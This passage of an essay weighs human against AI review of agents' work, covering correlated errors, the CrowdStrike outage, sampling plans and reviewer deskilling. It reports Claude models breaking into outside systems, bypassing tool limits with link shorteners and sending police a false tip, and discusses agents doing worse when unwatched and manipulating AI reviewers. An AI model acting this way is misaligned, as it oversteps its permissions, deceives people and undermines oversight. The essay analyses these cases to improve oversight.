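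In that study, the Haiku model at a high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. A rule that any named defect blocks the change until someone resolves it might be a better remedy than a second reviewer. It would have stopped those 16, though it would probably also have blocked some good patches.

### The 1986 experiment

Long before AI agents, engineers hoped that separate versions of a program would fail separately. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority result. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm if the other two are right.

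In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of a program, written by students at two universities, on a million simulated inputs each. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The students had worked separately but may have found the same parts of the problem difficult.

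Independence is also hard to demonstrate for very reliable programs. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs should both fail once in 100 million if they are independent. If 1% of their failures share a cause, both fail about once in a million runs, which is a hundred times as often. Ruling that out takes about 3 million runs without a joint failure. For programs that each fail once in a million runs, it takes about 300 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems need, and that other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

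N-version programming was also expensive, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. AI has removed much of that cost, and programmers have started experimenting again with many versions of the same program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But versions written by one model probably have more in common than versions written by 27 students did.

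### Checks that fail for other reasons

A check can be worse than an AI reviewer and still add more, if it misses different errors. Suppose a firm already has an AI reviewer that misses 10% of errors and wants to add one more check:

| Added check | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| A second AI that misses 10%, independently | 1% |
| A second AI that misses 10%, with 30% of misses shared | 3.5% |
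| A second AI that misses 10%, with 60% of misses shared | 6.2% |
| Tests that miss 30%, independently | 3% |
| An engineer who misses 40%, independently | 4% |

Tests can therefore be a better addition than the second AI even if they miss three times as many errors, because running code is a different kind of check from reading it. This advantage disappears if the same model writes the code and the tests. An agent that misreads a date format will write a test that expects the wrong date. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which AI-written tests repeated the error patterns of the model that wrote them, and argues that AI review needs a fixed reference to check against, such as a specification written by people.

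A formal proof is stronger than a test because it covers every possible input and a simple program can check each step. But it shows only that the code meets its specification. If the specification requires charging a customer again when a payment is retried, a correct proof will confirm that the code does so.

Hard limits don't depend on detecting errors. A firm could cap the refunds its agents can issue in a day, or give each new model to only a tenth of its agents for the first month. In the opening example, if the shared fault came from an update, the second rule would reduce the worst month from 10,000 failures to 1,000. It wouldn't help with a weakness that every copy already has and that only an unusual event triggers.

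#### Do people share blind spots too?

People make correlated errors too. Knight and Leveson found them among human programmers, and Goel and colleagues note that human interviewers favour candidates who resemble them. Two engineers on one team learned the same codebase and may share a mistaken belief about it. So even if AI reviewers' errors are correlated, a case for keeping the engineer has to show that the engineer's misses overlap less with the AI's than a second AI's would.

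With the numbers in the table, adding the engineer catches more errors than adding the AI only if the two AIs share more than about 36% of their misses. But the engineer costs $20 a check, and the AI perhaps up to a few dollars. If an agent has a 0.5% error rate and the AIs share 60% of their misses, choosing the engineer over the AI prevents about 22 cents more in losses per task when an error costs $2,000. When an error costs $200,000, it prevents about $22 more, which just about covers the engineer's cost.

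People have some advantages that these numbers don't measure. Monperrus, who wants AI to replace the engineer, concedes that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, while an AI may approve it without comment. Monperrus also warns that an attacker could add text to a change to manipulate AI reviewers into approving it. Text that works on one copy of a model would probably work on the others, but wouldn't work on an engineer in the same way.

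An engineer can also easily lose their independence by reading the AI's approval before the code. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and a wrong approval may mislead an engineer in the same way. A firm that pays for a human check because it differs from the AI's should have the engineer read the change before seeing the AI's review.

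## Failures of a kind not seen before

A novel failure occurs when an agent fails at a task unlike those used to measure its error rate, such as its first change to a refund system, or makes a mistake on familiar work that its tests don't look for.

A novel failure is missing from an agent's record because the conditions for it didn't exist, and it may be very common once they do. Most records contain no rare failures either, but a rare failure could have happened on any task and by luck did not. A novel failure could appear when a firm that has never charged anyone twice switches to a payment library that doesn't block duplicate charges. If customers retry 2% of 10,000 payments a day, the firm would then make 200 duplicate charges a day.

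An agent with a clean track record could still fail on every task of a new kind if the record contains no such tasks. A single trial would reveal a failure that happens every time, but only if someone thought to run it.

### How agents outgrow their records

Sometimes an agent's inputs or surroundings change, and the firm may not know it. A supplier starts sending invoices in another currency, or customers start uploading a new type of file. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, in which attacking those systems would have been the assigned exercise, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

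Firms also widen an agent's scope because it has done well. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 changes to text and page layouts with four faults, an error rate of 0.2%, and the team then lets it restructure databases. Those changes provide no evidence of how reliably it will restructure databases. The record may even overstate its reliability on text and layouts, because the team probably started it on the changes it seemed likeliest to get right. The record also gives the team a reason to relax review, so the checks may disappear just as the agent starts work it has never done.

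A new model version raises a similar problem, because users tend to extend to it the trust its predecessor earned. One simple way to express this is to count each of the old model's tasks as a fraction w of a task by the new one. If neither model has yet had a failure of some kind, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (w × old tasks + new tasks)

Suppose the old model has completed 10,000 tasks without a failure and the new one hasn't done any. Let w be the weight the firm gives each of the old model's tasks as evidence about the new model. If w is 1, the firm can conclude that the new model's failure rate is below 0.03%, and if w is 0.1, below 0.3%. If w is 0, it can't put any limit on the rate. The firm has to guess w, and its tests don't determine it. It will have written many of those tests in response to the old model's mistakes, so a new model that passes them all may still make mistakes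 of its own.

Judging a new model partly by its predecessors' record is reasonable, since successive models from one developer have a lot in common. An Anthropic risk report has an appendix on Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with past models, and links that continuity to a lower risk from differences between testing and real use. But the earlier record may be incomplete. One of the four break-ins involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. For about seven months, anyone who judged later models by that one was relying on a record that omitted the break-in.

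### The 21st input

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer outages in history, and no AI agent was responsible. CrowdStrike's software, called a sensor, runs in the core of Windows on customers' machines and watches for attacks. The company tests new versions of the sensor's code extensively, then releases them to its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. CrowdStrike also updates the sensor with small files of patterns to look for. It regarded these files as configuration data and sent them out quickly, without a staged rollout, so that customers could keep up with attackers.

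In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for patterns that detect a new type of attack. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 inputs but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The test data, which a person had chosen by hand, always had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value, and nobody noticed the mismatch.

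CrowdStrike released one pattern file for the template in March and three more in April, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and all four worked. On 19 July it released two more, one of which was the first to require a specific value in that field. The Content Validator, which checks such files before release, passed that file because the validator was also written to expect 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor then tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

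Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) cites the tests done in March, trust in the validator, and the earlier successful releases as the reasons for releasing the file without further testing. If each of the four earlier releases had reached 8.5 million machines, the record would have been 34 million installations without a crash, and the rule of three would have put the crash rate below 1 in 11 million. But none of those releases used the 21st input, so they provided no evidence about the crash rate of files that did.

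The bug was a read past the end of a list, one of the oldest mistakes in programming, but it had not appeared before in this template's record.

#### Checks that don't need to foresee the fault

An engineer reviewing the July file would probably have approved it. The pattern in the 21st field was normal, and the mismatch was in code that CrowdStrike had shipped almost five months earlier. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask whether anyone had used this field before. A simple program can also check this by comparing each new file with all the previous ones.

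Some of CrowdStrike's repairs deal with this particular fault. The company now tests every field with a specific value, and the validator compares the number of inputs with what the sensor supplies. Other repairs would have worked even if nobody had anticipated the fault. The sensor now blocks any attempt to read past the end of the list. New files also go to a small group of machines first, and CrowdStrike withdraws them if problems appear. If the July file had gone first to 10,000 machines, it would have crashed at most that many instead of 8.5 million.

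CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it. But many of the machines that had crashed couldn't stay online long enough to download the corrected version, so at first people had to repair them by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of sensors to come back online. A firm that relies on undoing its agents' mistakes needs to know whether a mistake could also disable the means of undoing it.

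### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers actions that its Claude models took during testing and everyday use inside the company. In some cases a model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it got past limits in its web-fetching tool by using link-shortening services, which whoever set the limits had presumably not considered.

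In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July it reached a page about the murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page contained no description of a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

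The instructions' rule on destructive actions arguably covered a false tip in a murder case. But the rule works only if the model interprets it as its authors would have, and this model didn't.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judges that all the cases of these kinds it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this one, but the spam label prevented the harm, rather than any check on Claude.

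Anthropic's search for the earlier break-ins suggests why such incidents can take so long to find. It first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test, and in July it reported three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude read those. At a minute each, reading them would have taken one person working full time about 77 years. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

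Only automation could cover that much material, but a search still depends on what its designers tell it to look for. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its October report much less severe than the break-ins, so a search for anything as bad as a break-in could have passed over a polite note to the police and still worked as designed. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". That monitoring should catch the next false tip, but it is harder to know whether it would catch something quite different. For now, switching off internet access does more to prevent failures of that kind.

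### Do people notice the unexpected?

The case for a human reviewer is that a person who knows what the firm wanted can notice problems nobody wrote a test for. Most people would have refused to approve the Philadelphia tip, even without a rule about forms. Epoch's staff could recognise that an AI's "finding" about missing answers was a fault in the AI's own experiment, because they knew what the experiment was for.

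But a reviewer who knows what was wanted may still not notice when something else turns up. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for small lumps in lung scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lump, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

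Radiologists can miss unexpected things that matter medically, as well as irrelevant ones like a gorilla on a lung scan, which a skilled radiologist might be right to ignore. In *The Invisible Breast Cancer*, a 2021 study by Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, fifty radiologists checked scans for lung cancer, and the last scan also showed a breast tumour 9 cm across. Two-thirds of them missed it, and more experienced radiologists were no better at noticing it.

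In a follow-up, the researchers asked 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the tumour. The instruction made far more difference than expertise. An engineer asked to confirm that the tests pass and the code follows the style guide is like the first group, while one asked whether the firm would want the change at all is closer to the second.

The evidence on unanticipated errors in AI output is more limited, and it isn't encouraging. Few of the people whose medical AI became less reliable during a session mentioned the decline unprompted, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran checks that couldn't have revealed a silent defect. Neither study included anything as blatant as a false statement to the police, and people may be much better at noticing errors like that.

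#### Many chances or one

Weak review can still catch new kinds of failure, because they often recur. Suppose engineers notice an unfamiliar error one time in six, as the radiologists did with the gorilla. If the new payment library leads the agent to make the same error in ten changes, and ten different engineers each read one, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%. After that, everyone knows what to look for, and somebody can write a test. If one engineer reads all ten, the chance is probably much lower, since someone who isn't looking for a problem in the first change is unlikely to start looking in the fourth.

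This doesn't help when the first instance does all the damage. CrowdStrike's file reached millions of machines within 78 minutes, so a reviewer would have had only one chance to check it, with perhaps a one-in-six chance at best of catching the fault.

### Where a person adds something

A pre-written check is usually better than a person at catching an obvious failure, even if the cause is completely new. If the firm tries each change on a few machines first, a program can detect that one has stopped responding without identifying the cause.

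Such checks can also catch some silent failures. A rule that nobody pays twice for one order would catch the double charge, whichever library or model caused it. The rule describes what has to stay true, so its author doesn't need to foresee how it might break. A firm can write rules like this for money, data access and anything else it can define precisely.

The remaining failures break an expectation nobody has written down. The false tip broke no explicit rule about forms, caused no crash and changed no number on a dashboard. A person approving it beforehand would have added a check that the written rules lacked. Reading its two or three sentences would have taken perhaps ten seconds, or about 20 cents of the engineer's time. But approval works only if such requests are few, because someone who approves 10,000 harmless forms may well approve the tip too.

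To catch a new kind of failure, a reviewer has to be able to see the fault in what they are reading, which rules out faults like CrowdStrike's. Their job also has to be broad enough that they look for more than a known list of errors. Review matters most when the action is hard to reverse, because otherwise the firm can wait for someone to complain.

An AI reviewer isn't limited to pre-written checks either, and a capable one might well have objected to the tip, since an AI can also know that it is wrong to lie to the police. A second copy of Haiku 4.5 with the same instructions would be less likely to object. A person's more lasting advantage is knowing things that nobody has told the AI, such as what a customer said on the phone or why the team abandoned a similar design two years ago. An engineer who has read only the agent's instructions lacks this advantage, however carefully they read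 the change.

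## Partial review, and whether full review can be restored

A firm can check a random share of an agent's tasks (sampled review) or only the ones it judges risky (risk-based review), and go back to checking everything if the results are bad. Under Deming's all-or-none rule, checking a fixed sample never beats the better of checking everything and checking nothing, but the rule assumes a steady error rate. When an agent's errors come in clusters, a few checks can be worth far more than the errors they catch, because they can show the firm when to return to full review.

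### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published an inspection plan for production lines that turn out a continuous stream of items. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets it out:

1. Inspect every item until a set number in a row, i, are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random.
3. As soon as an inspected item turns out to be defective, go back to step 1.

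For a coding agent, i might be 100 and f might be 10%. An engineer reads every change until 100 in a row contain no mistake, then reads one change in ten, and returns to reading them all after finding a faulty one. The firm doesn't have to know the agent's error rate in advance, because the amount of review adjusts to what the engineer finds. If the engineer never misses an error, the share of changes they read in the long run is

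f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

which is about 15% at an error rate of 0.5% and 95% at an error rate of 5%. If the engineer catches only 60% of errors, p × d replaces p, and the shares become 13% and 70%. Careless reviewers therefore end up with less to read, because the errors they overlook count as good items.

With these settings and a reviewer who misses nothing, the plan also keeps the delivered error rate below about 1.1% in the long run, however bad the agent is. The rate is highest when the agent is wrong about 2% of the time, because a better agent makes fewer errors and a worse one spends more of its time under full inspection.

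That limit holds only if the process is in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define as every item having the same probability of a defect, independent of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but the limit becomes (1 − f) / (1 + i × f), or 8.2% in the example. According to a result that Hryniewicz cites, defects would reach this limit only if an all-knowing "evil demon" controlled the production line and tried to outsmart the inspector. That is hardly realistic for a factory, but an AI agent that could tell when reviewers were checking less, and did worse work then, would be closer to that demon. A firm therefore shouldn't let its agents see how much of their work it is checking.

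A more ordinary danger is that the error rate jumps suddenly, perhaps after a change of model. If the engineer reads a fraction f of changes and catches a fraction d of the errors in them, and a fraction p of all changes are faulty, the chance that they find nothing wrong in the next N changes is (1 − f × d × p)^N. If the error rate jumps to 10% while the engineer reads one change in ten and catches 60% of errors, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty change in the next 500, about 50 of which will be faulty.

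Hryniewicz considers the plan's weakest point to be that a single defect brings back full inspection, since inspectors have to keep changing their schedules. Dodge later proposed a version that returns to full inspection only if a second defect follows soon after the first. In one version that Derman and colleagues proposed, the inspector also goes back and inspects the rest of the batch that the defective item came from. This suits agents well, because defects in neighbouring changes may share a cause and the firm may still be able to undo those changes.

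### What a 1% sample finds

Suppose a firm's agents complete a million tasks a month. Engineers check a random 1% of them and catch 60% of the errors in those tasks. At $20 each, the 10,000 checks cost $200,000 a month. Full review would cost $20 million.

If the agents make 100 isolated failures in the month, each has a 1% chance of being in the sample and a 60% chance of being caught if it is. The engineers catch 0.6 failures a month on average, and none in more than half of months. If each failure costs $2,000, the firm spends $200,000 to prevent $1,200 in losses.

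Now suppose the failures come from a shared fault that spoils 1% of all tasks, or 10,000 in a month. Each failure still has only a 0.6% chance of being caught, but the engineers need to catch only one. On average they catch one after 167 failures, or about half a day of the agents' work. If the firm then stops the agents and repairs the fault, it loses about $333,000 instead of $20 million.

In the earlier example, such a fault had a 1% chance of striking each month. The table compares three levels of review on that assumption:

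| Share of tasks checked | Monthly cost | Isolated failures caught, out of 100 | Failures before engineers find a shared fault | Average monthly loss prevented from shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 0.06 | 1,667 | $167,000 |
| 1% | $200,000 | 0.6 | 167 | $197,000 |
| 100% | $20 million | 60 | 2 | $200,000 |

Checking one task in a thousand costs a thousandth as much as full review and provides most of its protection against shared faults, but almost none against isolated failures. If a leak of customer records happens once in a million tasks, even a 1% sample would miss it 99.4% of the time.

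Sampled checks can also happen after the work has gone live. They are useful because they prevent later failures, so the firm loses little by letting the sampled task take effect and doesn't have to delay any work.

The figure of 167 depends on the engineers' chance of recognising this particular fault. If all 10,000 failures look alike, an engineer who can't recognise the fault in one won't recognise it in the others. At a catch rate of 5%, the engineers would find the fault only after about 2,000 failures.

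Somebody also has to realise that the first error isn't a one-off. If 1% of tasks are bad and the engineer responds by checking another 100 at random, the chance of finding a second failure is only 45%. Checking 500 raises the chance to 95% and costs $10,000. A firm that wants to catch faults affecting 1% of tasks should therefore set i nearer to 500 than 100.

For sampling to reduce the damage, the fault also has to last longer than it takes to review the sample. CrowdStrike's faulty file did its damage within 78 minutes, so engineers who read a sample the next morning would have learned what caused the outage but would not have reduced it.

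Reading a million changes a month would occupy about 1,700 engineers, so step 3 of Dodge's plan is impractical if the agents keep working. In practice, going back to full inspection would mean pausing the agents until someone has found the cause.

### Choosing the risky tasks

Risk-based review directs the same budget to the tasks where errors would cost most. Suppose that 20 of the 100 isolated failures would cost $200,000 each and the other 80 would cost $2,000 each. The firm's engineers check every task that involves payments, customer records or access rights. There are 10,000 of these tasks, and they contain 15 of the 20 expensive failures. The engineers catch nine of those 15, so $200,000 of checking saves $1.8 million. A random sample of the same size would save about $25,000 on average.

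The other five expensive failures happen in tasks that nobody flagged as risky. No engineer reviews those tasks, so hiring better engineers wouldn't help. A shared fault could also spoil 10,000 ordinary tasks without affecting any flagged ones. A firm that reviews by risk should therefore also review a small random sample of tasks. In this example, reviewing one task in a thousand costs $20,000.

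The list of risky tasks contains only what the firm has foreseen. CrowdStrike, for example, hadn't considered its pattern files risky enough for a staged rollout. Other firms may choose what to review based on who is asking rather than what the agent is doing, as Amazon reportedly did when it required a senior engineer's approval for junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes.

#### Relying on the agent's confidence

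An agent can also help to choose the tasks, if it is less confident about the ones it gets wrong. *READY or Not* tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and assumed that a person would review the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

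(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

They used half of the questions to pick each system's threshold and the other half to test whether it met a reliability target.

The share of cases that needed human review rose quickly with the reliability target. Claude Opus 5 needed review of 0.8% of cases to reach 71% reliability, 22% to reach 76%, and 38% to reach 80%. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, so review could not raise reliability above 90%.

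Less accurate reviewers have to check many more cases to reach the same reliability, because each review adds less. Across all the systems and 31 reliability targets, a person would have to review 39% of cases on average if reviewers were always right, 53% if they were right 90% of the time, and 76% if they were right 80% of the time. At 80% accuracy, every case went to a person in nearly two-thirds of the combinations of system and target.

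The study had no real reviewers, and *READY or Not* points out that the cases an agent is unsure about may be systematically harder. If people are also less accurate on those cases, the 90% assumption is too generous.

A system's confidence doesn't identify every error. At the 76% target, people would have reviewed 30% of Claude Sonnet 5's cases. The system was confident about the remaining answers, but about 16% of them were wrong. Some systems barely distinguish between cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, and people would have had to review every case to meet the same target.

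These systems were wrong in about a quarter to a third of cases, so none of them was near the point where review stops being worthwhile. A better agent would need less review, but it would take more evidence to show that it was reliable enough. In one test, GLM-5.2 appeared to reach 76.2% reliability with review of only 11% of cases, but 375 test cases were too few to show with 95% confidence that its reliability exceeded 76%. By the rule of three, showing that an agent is right on at least 99.9% of the answers it gives without review would take a test of about 3,000 such answers with no errors.

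### Making errors cheaper

A firm can also lower L by keeping unreviewed errors from costing so much.

Staged release means giving a change to a small group of customers before everyone else. Suppose an uncaught error costs $2,000 if it reaches every customer, and that the cost is proportional to the number it reaches. The firm releases each change to 5% of customers first, and 40% of faults become obvious at that stage. An obvious fault then costs $100 and a silent one still costs $2,000, so the average is

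0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,240

and the break-even error rate rises from 1.7% to about 2.7%. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from silent faults. If the firm cut the first group from 5% of customers to 1%, it would save another $32 per error. If it improved its monitoring so that 80% of faults became obvious, it would save $760, and the break-even rate would rise to 6.9%. How much a staged release helps depends mostly on how well the firm can see what is going wrong.

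Undoing a change has the same limitation, because someone has to notice the mistake first. The mistake can also disable the means of undoing it, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an incident in which an agent had access to both a database and the data needed to restore it. A warning in the agent's instructions wouldn't have removed that access. The remedy is to keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work.

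Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a stranger, cannot be undone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends expanding an agent's authority one type of action at a time, without treating a good record on one type as evidence about another, and always requiring approval for some actions. After a good record on interface changes, an agent might be allowed to merge them without review but still need a person to approve every bank transfer.

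### Whether the reviewers are still able

Someone has to resume full inspection when a sample turns up a defect, judge the flagged payment change, or work out what a shared fault has damaged. These plans all assume that person still has the fallback skill, the ability to do or judge the work without the AI's help. A firm that has checked one task in a thousand for two years may have few such people left.

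The closest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study at several medical centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced AI to help detect growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

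*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the study has since been corrected to restore a variable missing from its analysis, and that other researchers have published letters disputing that AI caused the fall. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that an observational study can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. If the fall was entirely a loss of skill, skill dropped by about a fifth. The same drop would cut the engineers' catch rate from 60% to 47% and raise the break-even error rate from 1.7% to 2.1%.

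Evidence from aviation points the same way, though it doesn't settle the cause. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. Skills can also fail to develop. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites research in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were then worse at reading and debugging code unaided, which are skills a reviewer needs.

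#### What a firm gains by keeping people in practice

Singh and colleagues model the decision over two periods. In the first, a firm chooses how much of a task to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving the worker lowers output in that period but builds the worker's skill, or at least slows its loss, and the firm may need that skill in the second period if the AI fails.

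They distinguish capability, which is how good the AI's work is when it functions, from reliability, which is how often it functions. Greater reliability makes a fallback less necessary and gives the worker fewer failures to learn from. A firm may therefore involve its workers most when the AI is moderately reliable, since workers have nothing to prepare for if the AI never fails, and it is barely worth using if it fails constantly.

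Workers can also take their skill to another employer, so the firm pays for practice that may benefit a competitor. In the model, this leads firms to invest less in skill if workers don't care much about what a job teaches them. If workers do care, firms may offer practice to attract them, but the firms then concentrate it on people who are already nearly as good as the AI. That might preserve a firm's best reviewers for now but do little to train their successors.

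#### How much practice keeps a skill

Bauer uses a similar model to calculate how much work people must do to keep their skill. Suppose people work on a share h of cases and leave the rest to the AI. They learn at a rate φ, but only from cases where the AI fails, which are a share π of the total, so they gain φ × π × h. They forget at a rate γ in proportion to the cases they don't work on, and so lose γ × (1 − h). Their skill stays constant when the gain equals the loss:

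h = γ / (φπ + γ)

For software, Bauer assumes that the AI fails in 30% of cases, φ is 0.60 and γ is 0.55, which makes h 75%. For radiology, the AI fails in 10% of cases, φ is 0.40 and γ is 0.45, which makes h 92%. Most of the difference comes from the failure rate, since h would be 90% for software if the AI failed in 10% of cases. People have to do more of the work themselves as the AI improves. At the break-even error rate of 1.7%, engineers would have to work on 98% of tasks, so the firm would hardly be using its agents.

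These numbers depend on parameter values that Bauer chose as plausible and did not estimate. Bauer used the disputed colonoscopy study to justify a high rate of forgetting in radiology. The assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures matters even more, and it seems doubtful, since an engineer who writes a function by hand presumably learns something whether or not the agent would have got it right.

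Bauer also calculates what happens if people learn half as much from checking a correct answer as from dealing with a failure. The figure for radiology falls from 92% to 67%, and the software figure at a 1.7% error rate falls from 98% to 64%. Bauer thinks the real ratio is much lower than half, citing the experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms. But that experiment measured how the radiologists rated the images, not what they learned. The result depends on how much people learn from checking correct answers relative to dealing with failures, which nobody seems to have measured.

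Even 64% would be a lot of work to take back from an agent. But the formula applies to each person, so a firm could keep five of its fifty engineers in practice and let the others' skills fade, which would leave it with five people to call on.

#### Better checkers and weaker reserves

Gan and Gan find a similar problem without assuming that people learn only from failures. In their model, an automated checker and skilled people both help to detect errors, and the checker sometimes becomes unavailable. The better the checker, the less human skill adds while the checker is working, so a firm that weighs all the costs chooses to pay for less of it. They simulated firms with three different checkers:

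| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model, not measurements. The firms in it bear the full cost of every error and know that skills fade, so carelessness doesn't explain the weak reserve. The firm with the best checker is better off on average. Over a long history, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the firm with the worst checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, while the firm with the worst checker misses 23.0%.

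People who think firms can safely drop review could accept all of this and still say the trade is worth making. Their argument depends on errors being no more common when the checker is down. Gan and Gan note that a system change might both disable the checker and introduce errors, and a firm that hadn't expected this would have kept too little skill. Keeping more skill in reserve needn't be expensive. In their example, the firm with the best checker could guarantee that it would catch at least half of errors during any interruption for about 15% more than its cheapest policy costs.

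Training people after the problem appears isn't a substitute for having enough skill beforehand. Suppose a firm needs a skill level of 1 throughout an emergency, skills fade by 10% a period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. A firm that starts at 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before the training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above, it has to start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37. Training already under way would lower this starting level, as would any practice people get from doing the checking themselves.

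#### Keeping a reserve, or doing without one

Some industries already require workers to practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to the controls. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Mitchell and colleagues want firms that use AI agents to adopt similar habits, including rotating human overseers and setting up routines that preserve the overseers' skills.

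A firm could measure whether its reviewers can still find errors by planting some and having reviewers look for them with their AI tools switched off. This would tell it more than counting hours of practice, which don't show whether the skill remains. Gan and Gan estimate that 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would be enough to tell a group that detects half of errors from one that detects 90%, but not to measure how much skill a group lost in a single period. A firm would have to repeat the test over a longer time to learn how quickly its reviewers are losing skill.

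Without such a test, a firm could wrongly conclude that it was right to drop review. Suppose the agent's error rate jumps from 0.5% to 3%. If engineers still caught 60% of errors, each $20 check would prevent $36 in losses, and the firm should bring review back. If they now catch 21.5%, as in the simulation, each check prevents about $13 in losses, less than it costs, so the firm would find that review still doesn't pay. The break-even error rate has risen to 4.7% because the firm stopped reviewing.

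Gan and Gan point out that a firm may need little or no human skill if it has a second checker that still works or can safely delay its decisions. Reviewers can also make up for lost skill by being more suspicious. In the simulation, the firm with the best checker detects 21.5% of errors at the start of an interruption if it holds up 5% of good work, and 50.6% if it holds up 20%.

In the extreme case, the firm switches its agents off. That stops every new failure, even if nobody at the firm can still read the code. But somebody then has to do the million tasks a month that the agents were doing, or the firm's customers have to manage without that work.
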